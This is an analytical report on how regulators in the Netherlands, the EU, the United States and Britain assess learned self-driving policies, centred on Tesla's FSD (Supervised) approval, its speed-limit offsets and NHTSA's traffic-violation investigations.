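If the car's speed varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, 44 runs in each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 km/h. Track tests can't measure how often the car speeds in normal use. To measure that, Tesla would have to take random samples from all its driving, including driving on empty roads and at legal speeds, and compare the recorded speeds with official limits. It could then calculate the share of distance driven above the limit for each type of road and each size of excess.

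### No safety-critical event in 230,000 tests

Tesla's Study 7 examined the car's general driving ability in Europe. Between June and November 2025, safety drivers took it along one fixed route in each of six cities: Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Each crossing, traffic light, roundabout or other listed element on a route counted as a test. The car failed a test if the safety driver took over to keep it safe or legal. Tesla reports no safety-critical event in over 230,000 tests.

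Zero events do not imply zero risk. If each test has the same probability $p$ of an event and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 230,000 tests, this gives an upper bound of about 1 in 77,000 per test. A single run contains about 380 tests, so up to roughly one run in 200 could include an event. The 611 runs covered about 22,900 km, so the bound is equivalent to one event every 7,600 km, which is less than many people drive in a year.

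Even this bound applies only to driving like that in the study. The car passed the same junctions repeatedly, up to 184 times on the Barcelona route, which gives little evidence about junctions elsewhere. If the six routes had been drawn at random from European city routes, finding no event on any of them would still be compatible with up to 39% of routes producing one when driven as often. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty and says it did not intend them to be statistically representative. Their difficulty probably makes the result more impressive than the same number of tests on ordinary streets.

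A test may also involve no other road user. In one set of results for rain, every count is a multiple of 16, including 704 crossings, 512 bike lanes and 112 tram crossings, which fits 16 runs past the same fixed elements. So a crossing seems to count as a test each time the car reaches it, whether or not anyone is waiting, and driving over an empty one would count as a pass.

The result also depends on the safety driver. Tesla's table lists 2,267 failed tests, about 1% of the total. If each was a separate takeover, the driver intervened an average of 3.7 times per run, or once every 10 km. Nobody knows what the car would have done in those cases without a takeover. The absence of safety-critical events therefore reflects the car and a Tesla-trained driver together, and the policy alone might have done worse.

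The failures are informative about values, because they are unevenly spread:

| Road element | Tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 7.1% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 7.1% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 2.5% |
| Digital speed sign | 3,539 | 1.9% |
| Crossing | 47,474 | 0.3% |
| Yielding at a bike lane | 7,108 | 0.1% |

The car failed most often where it had to obey a sign or marking and least often where it had to give way to people. Human drivers also roll through stop signs, so imitation could explain part of this pattern. But the car may have misread the bus-lane markings, and empty crossings may have raised the pass rate for giving way. The reason for each takeover would help separate these explanations, but Tesla doesn't give it.

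### Comparisons with human drivers

Tesla also reports that, in its North American customer fleet in 2025, cars using FSD (Supervised) had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than cars driven manually with active safety features such as automatic braking.

Tesla concedes that these comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to use the system, and they may prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or at a confusing junction. Tesla separates the results by road type but says this can't remove such effects, and it describes the differences as associations, not causal estimates.

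Such a selection effect can be large. Suppose that one type of road has 0.4 collisions per million miles in easy conditions and 1.6 in hard ones, no matter who drives. People driving themselves drive equal distances in both, so their rate is 1.0. If 90% of the miles driven with the system are in easy conditions and 10% in hard ones, its rate is 0.52. The system then appears to cut collisions by 48%, although it prevents none.

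The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. On North American highways, FSD (Supervised) had 0.118 major collisions per million miles, 45% below the 0.213 for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. European drivers of such cars had 0.117 on European highways, almost the same as the system in North America. On small local roads, the difference between the system in North America and drivers in Europe was also not statistically significant, though the system did better on larger non-highway roads.

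Tesla has less direct evidence from Europe. Its engineering fleet drove about a million miles there with no collision that Tesla attributes to the system. At the collision rates of European customers driving manually on the same mix of roads, the expected number of collisions over that distance is about one, and the chance of having none is 35%. Tesla's trained operators also drove nearly two million miles manually in Europe to collect training data, without a collision.

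### RDW's reasons and the objections

RDW gave its main reasons in April. It said the system contributes to road safety when people use it correctly, because it supports a driver who remains in control. It also said strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", and stressed that the European software differs from the American version.

After a parliamentary discussion on 16 June, RDW published a fuller account, *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs, over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and an independent review of Tesla's statistics. RDW compared test vehicles using the system in Europe with recent Teslas driven without it. It called the system "at least as safe as" other driver-assistance systems, a weaker claim than it made in April.

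Comparing cars within Europe avoids the differences between roads on two continents. But the data from cars using the system covered only 1.8 million km, a distance over which manually driven Teslas would have had about one collision. RDW would therefore have had to rely largely on other signs of danger, such as emergency braking. Its explanation doesn't include the measures, the results, or any mention of speed limits or the speed offset.

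RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". At the average European rates in Tesla's data, manually driven Teslas would have had about 4 major and 13 minor collisions over that distance. RDW does not define "relevant". If there were no collisions at all, this is good evidence for the safety of the system and its drivers together, but the evidence is weaker if RDW means only that it found none that the system caused. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, so it could request the missing figures on speeding.

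The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, had sent RDW nine questions shortly after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked for evidence of a benefit beyond that of mandatory features such as automatic braking, and cited American research that found little sign of one. Other questions concerned:

- how the car checks that a driver's hands are available, for example when the driver is holding a phone
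- how well it performs at night and in other member states
- how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely on it too much over weeks or months
- whether RDW knew of the American investigations into the system, including one into traffic violations.

RDW's June explanation answers some of this in general terms, describing varied road and weather conditions and continued monitoring, but it doesn't include the underlying evidence. RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. An outsider can therefore criticise Tesla's published studies but can't check how much RDW relied on them.

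None of ETSC's nine questions concerned the speed limit. Sen Bhattacharjee's *Tesla Faces Crucial Dec. 15 EU Vote on Self-Driving Tech* reports that by September, however, ETSC was urging regulators to reject the system because drivers could set it to exceed the limit. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also criticises the prospect of a committee deciding behind closed doors based on a single national approval.

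### The governments and the vote

National authorities disagreed about speeding more than about the system's general competence. Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. In July the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused to authorise the system because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was faster. France began its own road tests in September.

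Germany took a middle position. CNA's *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech* reports that in October its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced an agreement with Tesla on a maximum of 10% above the speed limit. RDW adopted that figure in the Dutch approval four weeks later. It called the changes minor, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*.

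Sweden demands that the system obey the speed limit, while the German compromise lets it exceed the limit slightly to keep traffic smooth. Neither position depends on measuring how the policy drives. A 10% ceiling is easy to state and enforce, but the public accounts of the agreement do not explain why the figure should be 10% rather than 5%, or why it should be the same beside a school as on a motorway.

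The committee discussed the Dutch application in June and October without voting. It will meet again on 15 December 2026, and the draft agenda allows for a vote. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Twelve countries allow the system so far, including the Netherlands and, since November, Italy. On 4 December Tabarot said that France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). If all twelve, Germany and France vote yes, Tesla needs one more state and must also meet the population requirement.

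Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission is preparing a draft decision and that, according to a letter from the Commission, all the parties still consider technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

### A driver responsible for a speed the system chose

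Governments that have approved the system say the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law. Germany's ministry says drivers remain "100 percent responsible" for driving safely, according to inSüdthüringen's *«Assisted Driving»* (in German). Tesla takes the same position. It classifies FSD (Supervised) as Level 2 automation, which leaves supervision to the driver, and notes that the level reflects the intended division of responsibility, not the technology's capability.

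Type approval permits the function but does not raise the speed limit on any road, so a driver can break the law by letting the system operate as approved.

For the offset, this arrangement resembles ordinary cruise control. A driver who selects 10% above the limit has chosen to speed and can fairly be held responsible for it. The November changes strengthened that argument, because the driver must now choose the offset again after each start and confirm a higher maximum.

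The argument is weaker for the contextual setting. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h, the car's reading of it is uncertain, and traffic is moving at 62. The car speeds up to 62 without a new decision by the driver, who becomes responsible by failing to stop it. To stop it, the driver has to know the real limit, notice the change and override a system that is driving smoothly with the surrounding traffic. The pulsing sign helps only if the car has read the limit correctly, but the contextual setting exists for cases in which it may not have.

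Supervision also works better for some errors than others. A driver who sees that the car is about to enter a bus lane can take over, but a few extra kilometres per hour do not alarm the driver, and braking to the limit may annoy whoever is behind. People who drive at the speed of traffic have little reason to correct a car that does the same, so supervision is unlikely to remove a habit that the policy shares with its supervisors.

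Holding each driver responsible also doesn't address the pattern across the fleet. Tesla reported in September that European customers were driving more than a million kilometres a day with the system. If the system exceeded the limit without a driver's request on 1% of that distance, it would do so for over 10,000 km a day. A fined driver can lower the offset or turn the system off, but can't change how closely the policy keeps pace with speeding traffic. Tesla can change that by retraining the policy or restricting its speed, and RDW can make such a change a condition of approval.

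## Traffic violations after release: the US investigations of Tesla

Tesla needed RDW's approval before Dutch customers could use FSD (Supervised). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes if it suspects a problem with cars already on the road. The agency relies mostly on complaints, crash reports and the manufacturer's records to learn how a driving policy trades legality against progress.

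### From certification to recall

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. As Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026) explains, no federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can examine it afterwards, in stages described in Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*:

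1. **Preliminary evaluation:** complaints, crash reports or other data lead investigators to ask whether a safety defect might exist.
2. **Engineering analysis:** if the problem may be real and significant, they gather more detailed technical evidence.
3. **Outcome:** NHTSA closes the case if it finds no defect. If it finds one, it can force a recall or require other action.

NHTSA cannot seek a recall without an engineering analysis, according to Chakraborty (2026), who cites Reuters. A manufacturer can recall its cars sooner, as Tesla did in 2022 over the coded rolling stop.

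### Red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 on 7 October 2025. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas and lists 58 incidents. Fourteen involved a crash or fire, and ten caused a total of 23 injuries. Nobody died. The incidents include three kinds of violation, and some complaints describe more than one:

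- **Red lights:** In 18 complaints and one media report, the car did not stay stopped, did not stop fully, or misread or wrongly displayed the signal. Tesla also reported six crashes in which the car entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles.
- **Wrong direction:** In 18 complaints, two media reports and two of Tesla's crash reports, the car entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn past wrong-way signs.
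- **Wrong lane at a junction:** In six complaints, one media report and four of Tesla's crash reports, the car went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

At least some of the cars stopped completely at the red light before driving into the junction. This makes it less likely that they missed the signal entirely, although they could have detected it and then lost track of it, or stopped for another reason. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the layout may have contributed. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there, but the document does not describe what Tesla changed.

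The 58 incidents amount to about one for every 50,000 cars, but this is not a violation rate. Many owners may rarely use the system, and a driver whose car runs a red light without consequences may never report it.

NHTSA's investigation focuses on whether unexpected manoeuvres leave the driver enough time to intervene, because the driver remains responsible for supervising the car. It does not directly examine how the policy trades off obeying the law against making progress. An earlier warning might resolve NHTSA's concern without changing how the policy drives.

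### What NHTSA requested

On 3 December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed questionnaire, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. Its requests included:

- the miles driven each month with the system on and off
- the software and map versions in use at each incident
- a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the signal state the car perceived, any conflict with its map, its planned response and the driver's inputs
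- Tesla's tests and simulations of such violations, and any related changes to the system.

Failing to answer could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. The answers were due on 19 January 2026, but a week earlier Tesla asked for more time on every question except the first, which was about the number and details of the cars. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had to check 8,313 records by hand for possible traffic violations. It expected to check about 300 a day and then process ten relevant incidents a week. At that pace, processing the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks if each described a separate incident. If 5% of the 8,313 records proved relevant, processing the relevant ones would take 42 weeks.

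NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February. Electrek (2026) reports that the agency then gave Tesla until 9 March to deliver crash data, including video and vehicle logs. NHTSA does not appear to have published Tesla's substantive answers. The case appears to remain a preliminary evaluation, since no upgrade, closure or recall had been reported by early December 2026.

### Missing a red light or choosing to run it

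Suppose a car stops at a red light, waits, and then drives into the junction while the light is still red. It may have lost sight of the signal, or mistaken the next lane's green arrow for its own. It may have learned to set off when neighbouring cars do, which would be causal confusion. Or it may have detected the red light but learned from human drivers that it can go when nobody is coming. Only the last explanation involves trading legality for progress.

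An auditor could separate these explanations by sending the car through one junction many times, changing one condition at a time. In every run below, the car's own signal stays red, and the entries are the expected results under each explanation:

| Condition | Loses sight of the signal | Follows another lane's signal | Copies neighbouring cars | Willing to run a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
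| Clear view, empty junction | Rarely enters | Rarely enters | Rarely enters | Often enters |
| Clear view, cross traffic | Rarely enters | Rarely enters | Rarely enters | Rarely enters |
| Signal partly hidden, empty junction | Often enters | Rarely enters | Rarely enters | Often enters |
| Next lane's arrow turns green, no car in that lane | Rarely enters | Often enters | Rarely enters | Often enters |
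| Car in the next lane moves off, all signals red | Rarely enters | Rarely enters | Often enters | Often enters |

Comparing how often a car runs red lights at busy and empty junctions does not show whether it detected the red light. A car that mistakes red for green will still wait for a vehicle crossing its path, so it too will enter more often when the junction is empty. The auditor also needs runs with a clear view of the signal and no misleading cues, and ideally a log of the colour the car perceived. Even if the log records red, the planner may not have used that information.

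If the car entered the junction on red in 1% of empty passes and 0.1% of busy ones, the auditor would need roughly 1,100 passes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 20 customers' cars a day met a red light at the Joppa junction with the system engaged, they would provide 7,300 passes in a year.

Most of those passes would be uneventful, but they are essential to the comparison. Suppose that cars met 900 red lights at empty junctions and ran 18, and met 100 at busy junctions and ran 2. They ran 2% in both cases, so cross traffic made no difference. Without the uneventful passes, the 20 violations would look like a preference for going when nobody is around.

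Crash reports bias the sample in the opposite direction, because collisions with other vehicles happen only when there is other traffic. We therefore can't tell from the six red-light crashes whether the policy usually waits for a gap. If it did enter because it predicted a clear path, the prediction was wrong in those six cases.

NHTSA's questionnaire covers part of this evidence. For each crash, Tesla's timeline should show whether the car detected the red light and still planned to cross. The request also covers the results of any repeated tests Tesla ran at Joppa. NHTSA also asked how consistently the system obeys the law for each type of violation, but did not ask for records of uneventful passes at the same junctions.

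The law lets NHTSA conduct any investigation needed to enforce vehicle safety law, so it could probably request those records if Tesla kept them. NHTSA could also drive a Tesla through the junction, but it would need the older software to reproduce behaviour that Tesla has since changed. To hide the signal or have a neighbouring car move off on red, it would need a test track or a simulator. For a simulator, it would also need a working copy of the policy, which it did not request in the questionnaire.

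### Relying on Tesla's records

NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility shows how much the agency depends on the manufacturer's data. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

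The main concern is whether the system detects that its cameras can't see well enough and warns the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla began developing an update to this function in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. It later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

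*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document closing the preliminary evaluation, also notes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified and analysed uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

Such gaps can distort comparisons between software versions as well as the total number of crashes reported. Suppose an update cuts the true number of crashes from 20 to 12, while better records raise the share that Tesla identifies from 50% to 90%. The reported number would rise from 10 to about 11, and the safer version would look slightly worse.

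In a separate audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), NHTSA found numerous crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA followed up in October with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

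Outsiders see even less of the evidence. One of Tesla's answers in the visibility case has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire answer, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line counted 55 documents on the investigation's page and found that nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

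NHTSA can still demand detailed technical information. In July 2026 it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on 12 August. The agency asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data for two visibility functions, and requested random samples. It also asked for the functions' decision thresholds and their counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms.

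NHTSA asked Tesla which updates had reduced needless braking related to poor visibility, and whether it had observed "any tradeoffs", such as more missed detections. Less needless braking helps the car make progress and benefits the drivers behind it, but more missed detections reduce safety. A regulator can ask what threshold a visibility detector uses and why Tesla chose it. A policy that has learned to run red lights may have no such threshold, so an equivalent request would have to cover the training clips, how they were weighted, and the instructions given to the people who selected them.

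### The stop-sign crash in Buena Vista

On 6 July 2025 a 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The crash killed the Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a federal report in which Tesla listed its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted three fields of the report.

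The public evidence does not establish whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. Basic Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but it is not designed to stop at stop signs. If Autopilot was engaged, the crash is not evidence of what a network learned from human drivers about stopping. If FSD was engaged, an auditor would still need to know the software version, because Tesla's older software handled stop signs with hand-written code.

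The driver's actions matter too, because the driver could have taken over or pressed the accelerator before reaching the sign. Manufacturers must report a crash if such a system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and a car travelling at 45 mph covers about 600 metres in that time. The car's speed at the line would also help explain the violation, since a slow roll would resemble a common human habit, while crossing at full speed would suggest that the car had not detected the sign.

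Without these details, the crash can't be used as evidence of a learned trade-off. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that an ongoing investigation identified three more fatal crashes. The federal records for those crashes are also redacted, so the same problem applies.

### Robotaxis in school zones

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition about speeding by Tesla's robotaxis without a supervising driver, and it opened a file on 9 October. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of which involved a crash. Three of the incidents come from social media videos that the petitioner supplied.

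NHTSA must grant the petition before this becomes a defect investigation. It can refuse if it considers further investigation unlikely to find a safety defect, which is the reason it gave for rejecting a petition about Tesla's door releases. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates that the 120-day limit for a decision expires around 21 January 2027. But NHTSA took almost three years to close the petition in its *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026), so it may not meet that date.

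The videos may show that a robotaxi exceeded the limit, but they can't show how often this happens or why. Suppose a road's limit is 35 mph and falls to 20 mph during school hours. A car that drives at 35 mph at both times has probably missed the lower limit. One that slows to 27 mph during school hours may have learned from drivers who slow only partway, but it could also be reacting to children or slower traffic. The comparison should therefore include runs during school hours when the road is empty.

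If the petition is right, NHTSA will have to judge the speed the system chose. The agency can't just ask whether a driver had enough warning, because nobody is supervising the robotaxi.

### Faulty parts and small choices

Defect law works well for a part that fails. Engineers can inspect a cracked brake hose, compare it with a sound one and replace it in every affected car. The petition that NHTSA denied on 4 December 2026 raised a similar question about whether something in the car had failed. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reports that the petitioner blamed an electronic flaw for sudden acceleration, while NHTSA concluded that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Evidence about what the driver and the electronics did can help decide between those explanations.

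A car with a learned preference for progress may do exactly what training encouraged, without any malfunction, and each of its choices may seem defensible by itself. Suppose a habit such as pulling out into slightly small gaps adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a casualty each time. If 2.88 million cars each did this ten times a day, they would cause about ten extra casualties a year. Investigators would see ten apparently ordinary crashes with no broken part in common, and would have to decide how often a car may pull out into such a gap before the habit becomes a defect.

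Regulators have good reason to judge a driving policy by its outcomes and leave its internal trade-offs aside. A person hit by a car that ran a red light suffers the same injury whether the car failed to detect the signal or detected it and drove on. An outcome test also applies equally to written code and learned networks, so a manufacturer cannot escape it by using a system that nobody can interpret. NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect in PE25012 follows this approach by covering responses that may break traffic law, whatever their cause.

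I find this argument persuasive on whether a regulator should act, but weaker on whether a repair will last. If a confusing signal caused the incidents in Joppa, fixing the car's behaviour at that junction might be enough. But if the policy had instead learned to go whenever a junction looked empty, it could still run red lights elsewhere. A regulator tracking outcomes would eventually discover this, but only after more violations and perhaps more crashes.

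Judging outcomes also requires reliable counts of crashes and miles driven. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, the signatories warn that misleading safety statistics can hide whether Tesla's technology is creating defects and make it harder for NHTSA to assess the risks. The suspected under-reporting in the visibility case makes that concern credible, even if Tesla did not intend to mislead anyone.

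### Federal standards

There appears to be no federal standard for how an automated system should choose its speed or respond to a red light. Pulse 2.0's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Tesla Cybercab Self-Certification Following Austin Deployment* reports that NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings to update existing standards for automated vehicles by removing requirements that make little sense without a human driver. The article lists brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and rear-view mirrors as the subjects.

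Existing standards remain in force in the meantime. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla wrongly treated some of them as inapplicable to the Cybercab, its robotaxi without conventional controls. New rules on pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors would not govern how fast a Cybercab drives past a school. Unless NHTSA also writes a standard for driving behaviour, it will have to treat speeding there as a possible defect and investigate it after the cars are on the road.

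## A safety case for a learned driver under British law

Britain plans to examine a driving policy before it is used on public roads, whereas American regulators investigate it afterwards because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself in public with nobody watching the road. A company with an imitation-trained policy will therefore have to justify the policy's trade-offs before authorisation, including those that nobody chose. Wayve, a London developer of end-to-end learned driving, would have to do this if it applied.

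### The careful and competent driver

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a two-part test for self-driving. A vehicle travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Neither definition contains a number. The second allows for some infractions, so someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

Section 2 of the Act requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already use almost the same phrase to define careless driving, but they apply it to one incident at a time, after hearing what the driver could see. A regulator has to apply it in advance to every street the car may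 drive on.

The Department for Transport published a draft statement in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department considered requiring more than careful and competent driving, but decided against it because nobody had defined a higher standard and a stricter British rule could delay deployment. It also argues that careful and competent driving is already better than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

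Under the draft's ten principles, self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, behave predictably, and take particular care around vulnerable road users. Principle 1 includes obeying speed limits, which would leave little room for the setting that lets Tesla's cars keep pace with speeding traffic in the Netherlands. But the draft doesn't rank the principles. None of them concerns progress, so a car that crawled past every parked vehicle could satisfy most of them.

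The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, and collision statistics arrive only after authorisation. These are good reasons not to rely on a crash rate, but they are weaker grounds for using no numbers at all, because a regulator can measure how a driving policy behaves at a crossing before any crash happens there.

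Principle 10 matters most for imitation. Under this principle, human driving data used to judge a vehicle's safety should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Tesla's comparison with the median speed of surrounding traffic would probably fail this condition wherever most of the traffic was speeding. However, the wording seems to cover evidence about safety and may not cover training clips, so a company might be able to train its car on drivers who break the rules as long as it compared the car with drivers who follow them.

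### Who answers for the vehicle

Each authorised vehicle will have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The company must also collect and share data, according to PACTS (2024), a road-safety advisory body. The Act makes it an offence to withhold safety information or to give false safety information.

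Some vehicles will still have a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. The definition, as quoted by the law firm SHMA, covers someone who could control the car but isn't doing so while the self-driving feature is on. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives. The immunity can extend to an offence just after they take back control, if it results from something the car did earlier and they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. A vehicle that drives itself for the whole journey has no user-in-charge. Its licensed operator handles breakdowns and roadworthiness, as the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains.

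The British Act moves responsibility for the driving to a company that can change the policy, whereas in the Netherlands the supervising driver is responsible for a speed that the policy set.

### London by December 2026

Most of this system is not yet operating. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government expects to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A separate permit scheme for passenger services has allowed driverless trials since 15 May 2026. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) administers the permits, and in London it needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL).

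Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without using that scheme. TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). At the time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. In November, driverless services still lacked a permit and TfL's guidelines, and Waymo's British launch had slipped to 2027, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*.

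UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, drawing on Autocar, reports that the London service has 15 cars and that Wayve's system learns from experience, without detailed local maps or rigid rules. One car reportedly stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of Whitehall because it mistook the vehicle for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer round it. An outsider can't confirm that explanation. The car may instead have recognised that the vehicle was parked and given more weight to staying in its lane than to getting past.

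Wayve (2026) describes the rides as supervised and its technology as end-to-end AI. It does not appear to have published a safety case for the London service. Its published research includes GAIA-1 and GAIA-2, networks that generate driving video and could supply rare scenes for testing. Such scenes would be useful in a safety case, but they do not show what Wayve would claim about its policy's trade-offs or how it would support the claim.

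Another company's safety record cannot fill this gap. The department cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee doubts that such results will carry over to London's streets. Even in the United States, cars with a good average record can have a specific weakness. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after incidents that included three of them entering a construction zone.

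### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on these streets". The developer breaks this into smaller claims, argues that together they would establish it, and repeats the process until each remaining claim is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection. A critic can then dispute the evidence, or accept it and dispute whether it supports the claim.

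UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many hazards and topics that developers must either address or justify leaving out. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer that follows it must still choose one, and that choice determines how fast its car passes a crossing.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS, covers the learned parts. It divides the work into six stages:

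1. Define what the learned component must do and where.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Collect suitable data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on separate data.
6. Check it after installing it in the vehicle.

This approach suits a pedestrian detector, for which engineers can specify how far away and how reliably it must detect people. It suits an end-to-end policy less well, because there may be no separate detector to specify. Under AMLAS, training data should also be accurate. In imitation learning, a clip of a driver speeding past a hidden crossing would pass a check for recording errors, because it accurately records what the driver did, even though it is a poor example of what the car should do.

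ISO 26262 covers hazards from electronic systems that malfunction, whereas ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but whose design or specification is inadequate. A policy that learned to hurry past crossings hasn't malfunctioned, but engineers could treat its behaviour as a shortcoming under ISO 21448, though only after somebody had specified how much hurrying is too much. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers automated driving systems as a whole.

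### The UN regulation

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for rules on automated driving systems in June 2026. Parties to a 1958 agreement on mutual recognition of approvals voted unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. There is an identical set of rules for a second agreement, which includes the United States and China. The version for type approval, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object before it counts as adopted, and officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

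Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also:

- run a safety management system that auditors can inspect
- show that their simulators and other test environments are credible
- monitor the vehicles in service and report serious events
- record safety-relevant data in each vehicle.

The regulation relies more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in the session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Fixed tests would be easier to enforce, but developers could train their systems to pass them. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), called the safety case the draft's "center of gravity".

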